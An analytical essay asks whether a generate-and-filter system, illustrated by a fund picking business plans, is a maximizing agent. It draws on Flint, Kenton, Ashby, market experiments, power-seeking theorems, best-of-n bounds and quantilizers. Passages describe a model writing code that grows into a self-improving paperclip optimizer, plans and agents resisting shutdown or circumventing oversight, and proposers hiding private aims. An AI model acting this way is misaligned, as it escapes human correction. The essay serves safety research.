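In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so after being disturbed.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down and the program still finishes at about 1.414. Most software doesn't recover from this kind of change, and neither does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

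A single pass of the composite fails this test because it cannot repair its result. If someone replaces the winning plan with a plan for a bakery after the filter has run, no part of the system restores the winner. The composite does tolerate some earlier disturbances. If someone deletes the best plan before the filter runs, the filter returns the runner-up, whose forecast would average about $16.7 million in the example of five evenly spread plans.

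Flint always considers the whole physical system, including whatever is being optimized, so a larger system may pass where the software alone fails. If the fund's staff noticed the swap and ran the pipeline again, the staff and the software together would recover. Flint also doubts that we can usually single out one part of such a system as the optimizer. A person who works to make money needs a liver to do it, but it makes little sense to call the liver an optimizer.

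Flint's test does not measure danger. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley passes it. *Defining optimization* discusses such cases as "boring optimization", since most people care about optimization for being in some way unusual or impressive. A formula that gives the exact maximum in one step would fail the test, because it never moves toward anything.

Kenton and colleagues also define agency by a response to change, but on their definition agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30%. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn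 this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it won't adjust if the pipe gets wider.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure with two main checks. The first is whether the system changes how it chooses when an experimenter alters how some outcome comes about. The second is whether that response disappears when the system's choices no longer affect anything. This second check excludes systems that react for reasons unrelated to the effects of their actions.

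Suppose the government bans the solvent process, so the solvent plan would now earn nothing. If the fund's forecaster is a model trained last year and never updated, it still forecasts $12 million for the plan, and the fund can still pick it. The composite hasn't adapted, so it isn't an agent with respect to real profits. If the forecaster learns from new data, its forecast for the plan drops sharply, the fund picks something else, and the composite passes the test.

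Kenton and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. People worry that a system rewarded for clicks will push users toward extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier paper suggested instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that this would remove the incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If its developers fitted it to past click data, it reflects how people change in response to recommendations, so the system may still influence them in a goal-directed way.

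Kenton and colleagues also analyze actor-critic learning, which closely resembles a filter and a scorer. An actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic revises its ratings to match the rewards that follow. If the world changes, the critic's ratings respond directly, while the actor responds only through those ratings. Someone who left the actor out of the list of agents could conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong in any practical sense. Describing the system more coarsely, as a single agent that affects its surroundings and its reward, gives the right answer. Someone who examined only the fund's filter, saw that it just sorts numbers, and concluded that the composite has no tendency to seek profit would be making the same kind of mistake.

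The verdict also depends on which variables we include. If we consider only the chosen plan and its forecast, even the fund with the outdated forecaster counts as an agent, because it would return different plans if its scorer were different. It is an agent with respect to forecasts but not profits. The same issue comes up with thermostats. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count it together with the process that created it. By the same reasoning, the fund's software and the people who maintain it would count together as an agent.

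### The verdicts together

| Definition | What a system must do | Verdict on one round of generate-and-filter |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | Return the best available option | Yes, within the pool |
| Fits a utility function | Behave in a way that maximizes some utility function | Yes, but so does everything |
| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Make choices that a goal predicts better than a uniform guess does | A matter of degree; depends on pool size and generator |
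| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Search through options using an explicit objective | Yes |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Pick from a list of options, or steer along one path over time | Selection yes, control no |
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Return to its target after a disturbance | No |
| Adaptive agent (Kenton and colleagues) | Choose differently if its actions had different consequences | Only if the scores track those consequences |

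The composite does well on tests of choosing but badly on tests of carrying on after the choice, so the fund can't judge how worried to be just from whether the composite is called a maximizing agent.

### Choosing a plan and pursuing it

For safety, the useful question is whether the composite favors plans that gain resources or resist correction, the tendencies that make maximizing agents worrying. The fund can investigate this without settling what an agent is, by comparing how often such plans appear before filtering and among those the filter selects.

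For example, suppose that 1% of all plans involve contracts that make the business very expensive to shut down. These contracts also lock in customers, which raises profits, so 20% of the plans forecast to earn over $10 million include them. Nearly every pool of 1,000 contains a plan in that range, and if the share is still 20% among the very best of these plans, the fund will back a business that is hard to shut down about 20% of the time. The contracts are common among the winners because they raise the score, even if no proposer aims to keep the business running and the filter doesn't score plans on whether it survives.

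MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the final one. So if the fund's choice affects ten-year profit only through the business's market share after one year, the fund will appear at least as goal-directed toward market share as toward profit, even if its scorer doesn't explicitly include market share.

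This tendency depends heavily on the scorer. If the fund were choosing a sorting program by its speed on one isolated computer, a program that tried to acquire more computers would score no higher for it. Contracts that pay off in year four would add little to a profit forecast covering only three months.

Pursuing a plan differs from choosing one. Suppose the chosen plan calls for buying the town's only rail depot so that rivals can't ship their goods, and the town council blocks the sale. An agent pursuing the plan might buy the depot through a shell company or pay for a campaign to replace the council. The composite stopped running when it returned the plan, so it receives no information about the council's decision and doesn't search for a way around it.

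Resistance to correction usually requires this kind of response, because a correction is a disturbance the system has to recover from. That is why Flint's test matters here, even though a ball in a valley can pass it. Still, a plan can resist correction without any agent pursuing it if the proposer thought ahead. It might include a ready-made shell company or a contract with a large cancellation penalty, which would make the business harder to stop even if everyone involved later regretted choosing it. But unlike an agent, a written plan can't respond to obstacles its proposer didn't anticipate.

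Much therefore depends on how the winning plan is used. If the fund's staff read it, understand it and feel free to drop it, they can catch some of the problems the filter introduced. If they carry out instructions they don't understand, they provide much less protection. If they give it to an AI agent with a bank account and orders to make the plan succeed, the combined system can adjust course, recover from setbacks and look for ways around the council.

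Sometimes an output can act without anyone else carrying it out. Suppose the fund asked for trading programs instead of business plans. The winning program might monitor the market, adjust its positions all day and work around any limits its broker imposed. That program would be a controller, even though the filter had made only one choice from a list.

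## The argument that the goal lies in the selection criterion

None of the fund's thousand proposers tries to make as much money as possible, yet the fund backs the plan with the highest forecast every time. One explanation is that the composite does have a goal, and that anyone who searches the proposers for it is looking in the wrong place. The argument runs:

1. A system's goal is whatever it selects its outputs for.
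2. Replacing the scorer changes the direction of the outputs. Replacing the proposers with others of equal range does not.
3. So the goal belongs to the scorer and the filter, and limits on the proposers do not limit it.

If this is right, the fund is in trouble, because limiting the proposers is its whole safety plan.

The first premise is partly a decision about how to use the word "goal", but it rules some things out. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the relevant distinction with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes drop through layers of holes that get smaller toward the bottom, and only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects for smallness, and green balls get through only because they are small. In the same way, the fund selects for forecast profit, and contracts that make a business expensive to shut down are selected because they raise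 the forecast. By this standard, the composite's goal is forecast profit rather than the survival of the business, even if the winners are often hard to stop. The toy also has a goal by this standard, so having a goal is not by itself a reason for alarm.

The second premise describes an experiment and predicts two results. The first is easy to accept, since a fund that switched to ranking plans by forecast jobs would immediately back different businesses. The second, that new proposers of equal range would make no difference, is much less obvious, and whether it holds depends on what "equal range" means. The argument has a long history, and its precedents help show which parts of it are solid.

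### Random variety and a selector

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby asked whether people of average ability could build a machine that solves problems beyond any human intellect. He thought they could, by connecting a source of random variety to a device that selects from it.

Ashby thought new ideas were easy to generate. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce any number of them if someone has a way to read its output as ideas. A child doodling at random might write cos²x + sin²x = 1. That equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, singling it out takes about 73 bits, where a bit is one choice between two equally likely options. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if someone reads their left and right turns as a code, spell out this equation more than a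 hundred thousand times a second. This doesn't show mathematical ability, because the molecules spell out every false equation just as readily. In Ashby's account, a child who learns mathematics becomes less productive and more selective.

One objection is that the designer also builds the selecting device, so the machine can select only what its designer could have selected anyway. Ashby answered that selection can happen in two stages, just as a stoker uses a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace and the coal then releases much more, without breaking any law of physics. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows of two. Choosing one takes one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. Similarly, the fund's staff choose "profit" from a handful of possible criteria and leave the software to apply it to a thousand plans.

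Ashby's working example was a machine called the homeostat, made of four interconnected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles did not settle at the centre, the machine switched to new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations, and kept switching until they settled. Ashby did not know in advance which combinations would work.

The homeostat stops at the first acceptable setting, while an argmax filter ranks everything in its pool. Ashby also wanted answers to problems and declined to ask what intelligence "really" is. His paper therefore supports the claim that a mindless generator and a selector can together find things their designer could not, but it does not address whether the selector acquires a goal by doing so.

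### Markets without maximizers

Economists developed a similar idea. Their theories assumed that firms maximize profit, and critics objected that no firm knows enough about the future to do so. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that the theory did not need the assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will later be found, although none of them planned anything. Similarly, firms that happen to do profitable things stay in business and look shrewd afterwards.

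Alchian pointed out that a firm survives this kind of selection if it makes a profit, even if it doesn't make the largest possible profit, so mediocre firms survive when all their competitors are mediocre. The market therefore resembles a pass mark more than an argmax filter.

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) recounts a related result from Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. Suppose each consumer has $100 and spends a random share of it on apples. At $1 an apple, they buy 50 each on average, and at $2 they buy 25. Demand slopes downward, as in standard theory, but because of the budget rather than anyone's preferences.

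*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which replaced the people in a market with random number generators. According to Sunder's later account, twelve programs traded an unnamed good, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell, and each buyer a private value for every unit it could buy. At each opportunity, a seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200. Buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. A trade took place when a bid met an ask. The programs had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to get a good deal. Their only restriction was that they never proposed a price at which they would lose money.

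Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. In an earlier session with the same costs and values, human traders, mostly business students, had settled on prices in the low eighties. The random traders' prices varied more but also ended up close to the prediction. Allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that a market achieves, was around 99% in both markets. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found many, but none changed the result.

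At a price of $84, a buyer who values the good at $150 will bid at least that much 44% of the time, and a buyer who values it at $60 never will. A seller with a cost of $34 will ask for $84 or less about 30% of the time, and one with a cost of $100 never will. Most of the traders who should trade do, because the no-loss rule keeps the others out. When Gode and Sunder removed the rule, prices no longer resembled those in the human market.

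The later paper *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that the random traders are more rational than people had believed, because their trades leave them better off even though they do not maximize. The paper thus credits the traders with something that Gode and Sunder credited mainly to the structure of the market. To say where the "intelligence" of such a system lies, one must first decide whether the no-loss rule belongs to the traders or to the market.

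LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the efficiency of random traders also depended on their redrawing prices. In the original experiment, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the remaining traders drew new random prices. They simulated markets of 200 traders 500 times with this rule and 500 times without it. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it, when each trader got only one random price. The best run without the rule was less efficient than the worst run with it. Random proposers did well because they could try many times, which is also why a fund wants a large pool.

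These precedents show that a result can look like the work of a maximizer when no participant is maximizing anything. They give less support to the claim that the goal must therefore be in the selection process. Nobody in Gode and Sunder's market ranked outcomes by total gains from trade; the researchers calculated the total afterwards. If a market with no such ranking can achieve 99% of the possible gains, a near-maximal result does not show that there is a goal anywhere. The fund's case is stronger because its criterion is an actual component that someone can replace.

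### Dangerous answers from a system with no aims

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Veedrac, applies the idea to AI safety. The essay imagines a text-predicting model that has no wants, keeps no memory between uses and can do only about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. Its developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

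The developer in the story does not run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if they had. Copies of the model detect that they are uncoordinated and write code to fix that. One branch starts keeping records in a database and shuts down the branches that don't, which soon leads to a self-improving system directed at making paperclips. The model had no goal of producing such a system. It wrote the program because training had made it good at answering questions, and the program was a good answer. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very strong optimization, and that agents are among the most effective tools such optimization finds.

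The fund could encounter this directly, since the plan with the highest forecast might be to give $5 million to an autonomous trading program.

But the essay fits the argument about selection criteria less well than its title suggests. Veedrac's model has no scorer or filter. All the ability is in the generator, which acquired it in training. So the essay supports the idea that a system without aims can give dangerous answers, but it undermines the idea that only the selection criterion needs examining.

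Some readers concluded from the essay that agency and optimization power are independent. One commenter called this "clearly false for any reasonable definitions". Veedrac answered that working out the steps of a good plan is a different skill from carrying it out, or from wanting someone to. The commenter replied that, in practice, anyone who carries out a plan has to keep thinking along the way, so it is misleading to picture all the thinking as coming before the agency. Veedrac said that the system in the story instead produces each action as it is needed, and that being able to think of a good next action is still different from being an agent that takes it. The commenter admitted to having read the essay quickly but kept the objection.

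Both have a point, but about different systems. The fund's software finishes choosing a plan before anyone starts carrying it out, so the two are separate. Once the fund gives the winning plan to a system that must run a business for ten years, that system's effectiveness as an agent depends mostly on its skill at finding good next steps.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that most extremely optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the measurement itself is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed about the example and attributed its harmlessness to the narrow domain, since an output restricted to a number has little room for anything else. A plan written in free text has much more. By this reasoning, the fund's form with 400 possible plans is safe under any scorer, but its open-ended proposals are not.

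### Changing the target

The claim that a new scorer redirects the system has a mathematical counterpart. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters, such as the values it assigns to outcomes, reliably switches its choice from the first set to the second.

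Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A player who maximizes value runs into the ghost in the two arrangements where the ghost is worth 10, and stays alive in the other four. Survival is the best choice more often because it leaves more outcomes open. They prove more generally that if a procedure is retargetable in n distinct ways from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, then at least n times as many arrangements lead it to favour the larger set as the smaller. Since staying active and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, they conclude that retargetable procedures tend to seek power.

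An appendix extends the result to several rules weaker than maximization, including drawing k outcomes at random and taking the best, and quantilizing, where the system picks at random from a top fraction of outcomes. At first glance, this suggests that neither a pool of modest proposals nor a gentler filter would remove the tendency.

However, both proofs assume that every outcome is equally likely to be drawn, which is far from true of language models. Suppose a generator proposes the ghost 98% of the time and the cherry and the apple 1% each. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man ends up at the ghost, depending on how the scorer ranks the ghost.

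| Rank of the ghost | Uniform generator, best of 2 | Skewed generator, best of 2 | Skewed generator, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 56% | 99.96% | nearly 100% |
| Second | 33% | 98% | 0.004% |
| Worst | 11% | 96% | nearly 0% |

With the uniform generator, Pac-Man is more likely to survive than not whenever the ghost ranks second or worst, as the theorem requires. With the skewed generator and two draws, Pac-Man almost always dies, even when the scorer ranks death last. With a thousand draws, the scorer again determines the outcome. A quantilizer that picks from the top 5% of the skewed generator's outputs would choose the ghost at least 60% of the time under every ranking. So whether the scorer determines the outcome depends on the number of draws relative to the strength of the generator's bias.

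Turner and Tadepalli describe an extreme case of a generator that no scorer can redirect. DQN, an early algorithm for learning to play video games, never gets good enough at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to leave the first room. Rewarding it for treasures in other rooms has no effect, because it never finds them. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them toward many different outcomes. If so, scorers will matter more as generators improve.

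The theorem counts every rearrangement of the values equally, including many that no one would choose as a goal. A fund that picks its scorer deliberately could end up with one in the minority. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such results, including Turner and Tadepalli's, bear on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say that their results don't prove anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

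### Direction and competence

Ashby's way of counting measures each component's contribution in bits. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 supplies at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. Doubling the pool raises this limit by one bit, so a pool of a million allows only about 20.

The filter adds at most ten bits, and specifying a business plan takes far more. A one-page plan has perhaps 3,000 characters. If each could be any of 26 letters or a space, specifying the page would take about 14,300 bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per character. On that estimate, it takes roughly 3,000 bits to distinguish one sensible page from the others, and the remaining 11,000 or so distinguish sensible pages from gibberish. The generator supplies all of the 11,000 and nearly all of the 3,000.

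The claim that replacing the proposers makes no difference has a serious problem. If "equal range" means that the new proposers can write every plan the old ones could, then Ashby's vacuum tube qualifies, because random letters will eventually spell out any page. A fund that installed one would get the most promising of a thousand pages of noise, even though its scorer and filter were unchanged.

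Ashby's paper shows why the selector cannot make up the difference. A filter that checked a million candidates a second might need about 300 million years to go through all the possibilities for his 13-symbol equation. Ashby's main remedy was to break problems into parts. Trying every combination of 1,000 components with 100 possible values each is hopeless, but a machine that can judge each component separately needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. The fund's filter can't use this shortcut to combine the pricing from one plan with the location from another, because its scorer gives one number for a complete plan.

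Ten bits are still enough to change which kind of plan gets funded. Runaway successes make up 0.3% of the fund's plans, so selecting one takes 8.4 bits. Harmful plans make up 0.2%, so selecting one takes 9 bits. A pool of 1,000 is just large enough for either. The plan that needs ten separate insights turns up once in ten billion draws, so selecting it would take 33 bits, far more than the pool allows.

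The scorer supplies direction by determining which of the available plans the fund backs. The generator supplies competence, meaning nearly everything that makes a plan coherent and workable. The argument's conclusion that limits on the proposers do not limit the goal conflates direction with competence. Weak proposers don't change what the composite selects for, but they do limit how much of it the composite can get. A fund with incompetent proposers still picks the plan with the highest forecast, but it has only bad plans to choose from.

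### Generators with leanings of their own

A defender of the argument can respond by defining "equal range" more strictly. Suppose the new proposers are as skilled as the old ones, meaning that they produce forecasts of each size as often as the old ones do. Then the winning forecasts will be just as high on average, and nothing important might seem to have changed.

The fund's figures contradict this. With the original proposers, the winning plan is harmful about 40% of the time, which matches the share of harmful plans among those forecast to earn over $10 million. If a more conscientious set of proposers produces just as many plans in that range, but only 10% of them are harmful, the fund backs a harmful plan about 10% of the time. The scorer, the forecasts and the set of possible plans are unchanged. Replacing the proposers therefore cuts the rate of harm to a quarter without changing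 what the composite selects for.

The scorer therefore sets the direction only along the dimension it measures. Along every other dimension, the generator's habits pass through the filter.

How much of a generator's habit passes through the filter depends on how the habit affects the score. For example, 60% of the plans of every kind might tell the new business to rent its computers from the company that developed the language model. If that company charges the market rate, the advice doesn't change the forecasts, and 60% of the winning plans will include it, however large the pool is.

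If the company is expensive, and following the advice lowers a plan's forecast by a fifth, the filter selects against the habit. Including the advice changes a forecast range of $10 million to $20 million to one of $8 million to $16 million. With five plans of that quality in the pool and forecasts spread evenly over each range, the winner includes the advice about 27% of the time. With fifty, it includes the advice about once in 10,000 times. A habit that raised forecasts would become more common among the winners. If every plan included the advice, every winner would too, whatever it cost, because the filter would have no other plans to choose from.

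A large pool is thus a fairly good defence against leanings in the generator that lower a plan's score, provided that some of its plans lack them. It provides no defence against leanings that don't lower the score. These include leanings toward hidden harm, which by definition the score does not register, and any private aim that a capable proposer could serve while still writing an excellent business plan. A proposer that aimed to direct the fund's money to a particular supplier could score well and also achieve that aim. The composite would then be pursuing both profit and the supplier's benefit, so saying that the goal lies in the selection criterion would leave out the second aim.

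This also means that work on the proposers can be useful, contrary to what the argument implies. Making them less skilled mostly reduces the fund's returns, but changing what they tend to write when several plans would score equally well can reduce harm without lowering the forecast.

### Why separate roles might not add up to an agent

Drexler's open agency model, which gives proposing, criticizing, deciding and acting to different parties, leads to a very different view of systems like the fund. Drexler argues that people who worry about maximizing agents usually assume a unitary agent with one set of aims that it keeps over time. In his view, an open agency can accomplish a great deal without being a single agent.

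Organizations have long worked this way. When a town wants a bridge, several firms submit designs, engineers check them, the council votes, and a contractor builds the winning design in stages. This procedure reliably produces bridges, some better than any council member could have designed, but nobody expects the procedure to resist being cancelled.

A hidden aim would also have trouble surviving in the system the model describes. A proposer that aimed to divert money to a supplier would need critics to raise no objection, people to approve the plan and a contractor to report nothing odd. Drexler has argued elsewhere that this kind of collusion is fragile when the systems are trained differently, have different information and share no history. The fund gets little of this protection because it has a thousand copies of one proposer and no critics.

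Open agencies are also a problem for the replacement experiment. The winning designs change if stricter engineers replace the town's current ones, or if the voters elect a new council. The experiment locates the goal in a single component only when the system has a single scorer, as the fund does.

Someone who holds that goals lie in selection criteria can answer that the town still selects designs by a criterion, which is whether they pass the engineers' checks and win the vote. This is true, but it makes the conclusion much less worrying. The fear was that a composite would pursue one narrow quantity at the expense of everything else. A criterion that includes the engineers' judgement of safety and the council's judgement of the public interest is not narrow, although how good it is depends on the people applying it.

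Whether an arrangement works like this depends on who does the selecting, and each party's share can be measured in bits. Suppose the fund lets its forecasting model cut 1,000 plans to the ten with the highest forecasts, and then has its staff read those ten and choose one. The model supplies 6.6 bits of selection and the staff supply 3.3. The staff make the final decision, but two thirds of the selection has already been for forecast profit. On average the shortlist would hold three runaway successes, two harmful plans and five that are merely strong, so harmful plans would make up 20% of what the staff see, compared with 0.2% of the original pool. Staff who can recognize the solvent plan as harmful will remove most of the danger, but staff who pick the plan that sounds most profitable will add almost nothing to the model's filter.

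A summary of *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* makes a related point about Comprehensive AI Services, an earlier proposal of Drexler's in which many specialized systems do the work that people often imagine a single AI doing. According to the summary, the proposal suggests that advanced AI does not automatically have agency or seek power, although some pressures may push it toward both. For the fund, the pressure would come from time and money, because reading ten plans carefully takes days, while a rival that automatically backs its top forecast can act the same afternoon. If the fund responds by approving whichever plan tops the list, it will still have proposers, a forecaster and a staff with separate titles, but the forecast alone will determine which plan is approved.

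## How far one round of selection can move the output

The fund could back the plan with the highest forecast in its pool, or it could pick at random from the top few percent. Each rule has an amplification factor, the most by which it can multiply the base probability of any output. This factor limits how far the rule can move the result from what the proposers write unfiltered. If both rules have the same factor, they behave almost alike.

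### The best of n draws

If each proposer writes the solvent plan with probability p, a pool of n contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. So best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was under the generator. This limit holds whether the scorer's forecasts are perfect, meaningless or deliberately misleading, as long as every candidate comes from the generator and the filter returns one of them.

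Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score lower than y leaves the chance that the system returns y itself:

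Pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In one example, a model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. If the filter keeps the best of two draws, these become 9%, 72% and 19%, so the best output is nearly twice as likely. With twenty draws, its probability is 88%. That is an 8.8-fold increase, well short of the 20-fold limit for twenty draws, because an output that starts at 10% can't become more than ten times as likely.

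Any single business plan is far less likely than that, so percentiles are easier to use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to describe best-of-n, which multiplies the probability of a plan at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

 For a pool of 100, the weights work out as follows.

| Percentile of a plan's score | Factor by which best-of-100 multiplies its probability |
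|---|---|
| 50th | almost 0 |
| 95th | 0.6 |
| 99th | 37 |
| 99.9th | 91 |
| The very top | 100 |

Plans below about the 95.5th percentile become rarer, and only those at the very top reach the full factor of 100.

The same factor limits expected hidden harm. If c(y) is the hidden harm of output y, and c(y) is never negative, then

Σ Pₙ(y) c(y) ≤ n · Σ P(y) c(y)

because each term on the left is at most n times the matching term on the right. In the fund's figures, 0.2% of plans do $30 million of damage each, so an unfiltered plan does $60,000 of damage on average. Picking the best of 100 can raise this to at most $6 million. The actual figure is about $4.7 million, since 39% of such pools contain a plan forecast to earn over $10 million, and 40% of the winners from those pools are harmful. For a pool of 1,000 the limit is $60 million, but the actual figure is only about $12 million. The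 harmful plans have to compete with the runaway successes, and no plan does more than $30 million of damage anyway.

### An average measure of the same shift

Researchers more often measure the effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the system returns, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed its probability, then average over everything the system returns. For best-of-n, many papers give this as

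log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 nats for a pool of 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. In their example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because an output with a probability of one half can at most double. The formula gives 5.9 for a pool of 1,000 and keeps growing. It is accurate when a pool is unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is the usual case for long texts.

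KL divergence suits Beirami and colleagues' purpose, which is to check that a filtered model has kept most of its original abilities, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a rule returns an ordinary draw 99.9% of the time, and otherwise returns one particular plan that the generator would write once in ten billion tries. The divergence is only about 0.015 nats, far less than for best-of-100, yet that plan has become ten million times as likely. Because the divergence is an average, it can hide a large increase in the probability of a catastrophic plan, which the fund needs to know about.

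### The top quantile

A q-quantilizer ranks all the generator's outputs by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws from those in proportion to how often the generator produces them:

Q(y) = P(y)/q for outputs inside the top fraction, and 0 for outputs outside it

An output that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. In the three-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns the best output 20% of the time and the middle one 80% of the time. If several outputs tie at the boundary, Turner and Tadepalli divide the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the amplification factor is 1/q.

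Anyone who can sample from a generator can build a quantilizer with only a loop and a threshold, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, which draws one candidate at a time and returns the first to reach a set score. If 1% of draws reach that score, this is a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and needs 100 draws on average.

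Taylor's theorem about harm rests on four premises:

1. Each output's hidden harm is zero or more, so hidden benefits never offset it.
2. An unfiltered draw does some finite amount of hidden harm on average, k.
3. The quantilizer samples from the base distribution itself and not from an approximation.
4. The theorem covers a single choice.

Under these premises, a q-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most k/q, even if nobody has identified the harmful outputs. The proof is the same sum as for best-of-n, with 1/q in place of n. As MIRI summarizes it, choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

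The argument depends heavily on the premise about hidden benefits. Suppose half of the fund's plans do $1 million of hidden good and the other half do $1 million of hidden harm. Unfiltered plans are harmless on average. But if the harmful half also have the higher forecasts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 50% will do $1 million of harm every time. MIRI notes that Taylor recognizes this problem in the paper, and that it arises whenever ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

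Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected score. The protection must hold for every possible pattern of harm, because the designer doesn't know which outputs are harmful. All the harm might lie in a single output, so a rule that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base level for every pattern can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the base level. To maximize expected score within this limit, the rule gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until it has used up all the probability. It has then covered the top fraction q, so the rule is a quantilizer. A fund that could recognize some harmful plans could do better by removing those first.

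In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treats the score as an estimate that may be too high, but by no more than k on average across the base distribution. The rule with the best worst-case result is then a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result. For the fund, k is $60,000. If forecasts in the highest group are spread evenly between $10 million and $20 million, choosing from the top 0.5% gives an average forecast of $15 million and a harm limit of $12 million, which guarantees an expected gain of at least $3 million. Choosing from the top 0.1% raises the average forecast to $19 million but the harm limit to $60 million, so a fund that knew only the average harm could not rule out an expected loss of $41 million.

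### One limit for both rules

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% both have an amplification factor of 100, so they have the same limit on expected harm. The table compares them for scores that follow a bell curve.

| | Best of 100 | Random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor | 100 | 100 |
| Average score, in standard deviations above the generator's average | 2.51 | 2.67 |
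| Chance of outscoring a fresh, unfiltered draw | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Draws needed | 100 | 100 on average |

By most of these measures, the argmax filter moves the output less than the quantilizer does. The quantilizer always returns something from the generator's top 1%, but 37% of pools of 100 contain no such candidate, and the filter then returns something lower. The filter would need about 160 draws to match the quantilizer's average score, and its amplification factor would then be 160.

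Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n gives a better win rate for a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of computation. Which rule looks better therefore depends on whether the designer wants to limit the average shift or the worst case.

An argmax over a small, fixed pool is a limited optimizer, even though it always picks the best candidate in the pool. It approaches a true maximizer only as the pool grows. If the generator writes its highest-scoring plan once in a million draws, for example, a small pool will probably not contain that plan.

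| Pool size | Chance that the filter returns the highest-scoring plan | Amplification of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,950 |
| 1 million | 63% | 632,000 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 999,955 |

The filter hardly ever finds the plan that a maximizer would choose with 100 draws, but it almost always does with ten million. If that plan owes its score to a forecasting error, the extra draws make the output worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can deteriorate in this way when there are too many draws.

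### Picking from the top of a pool

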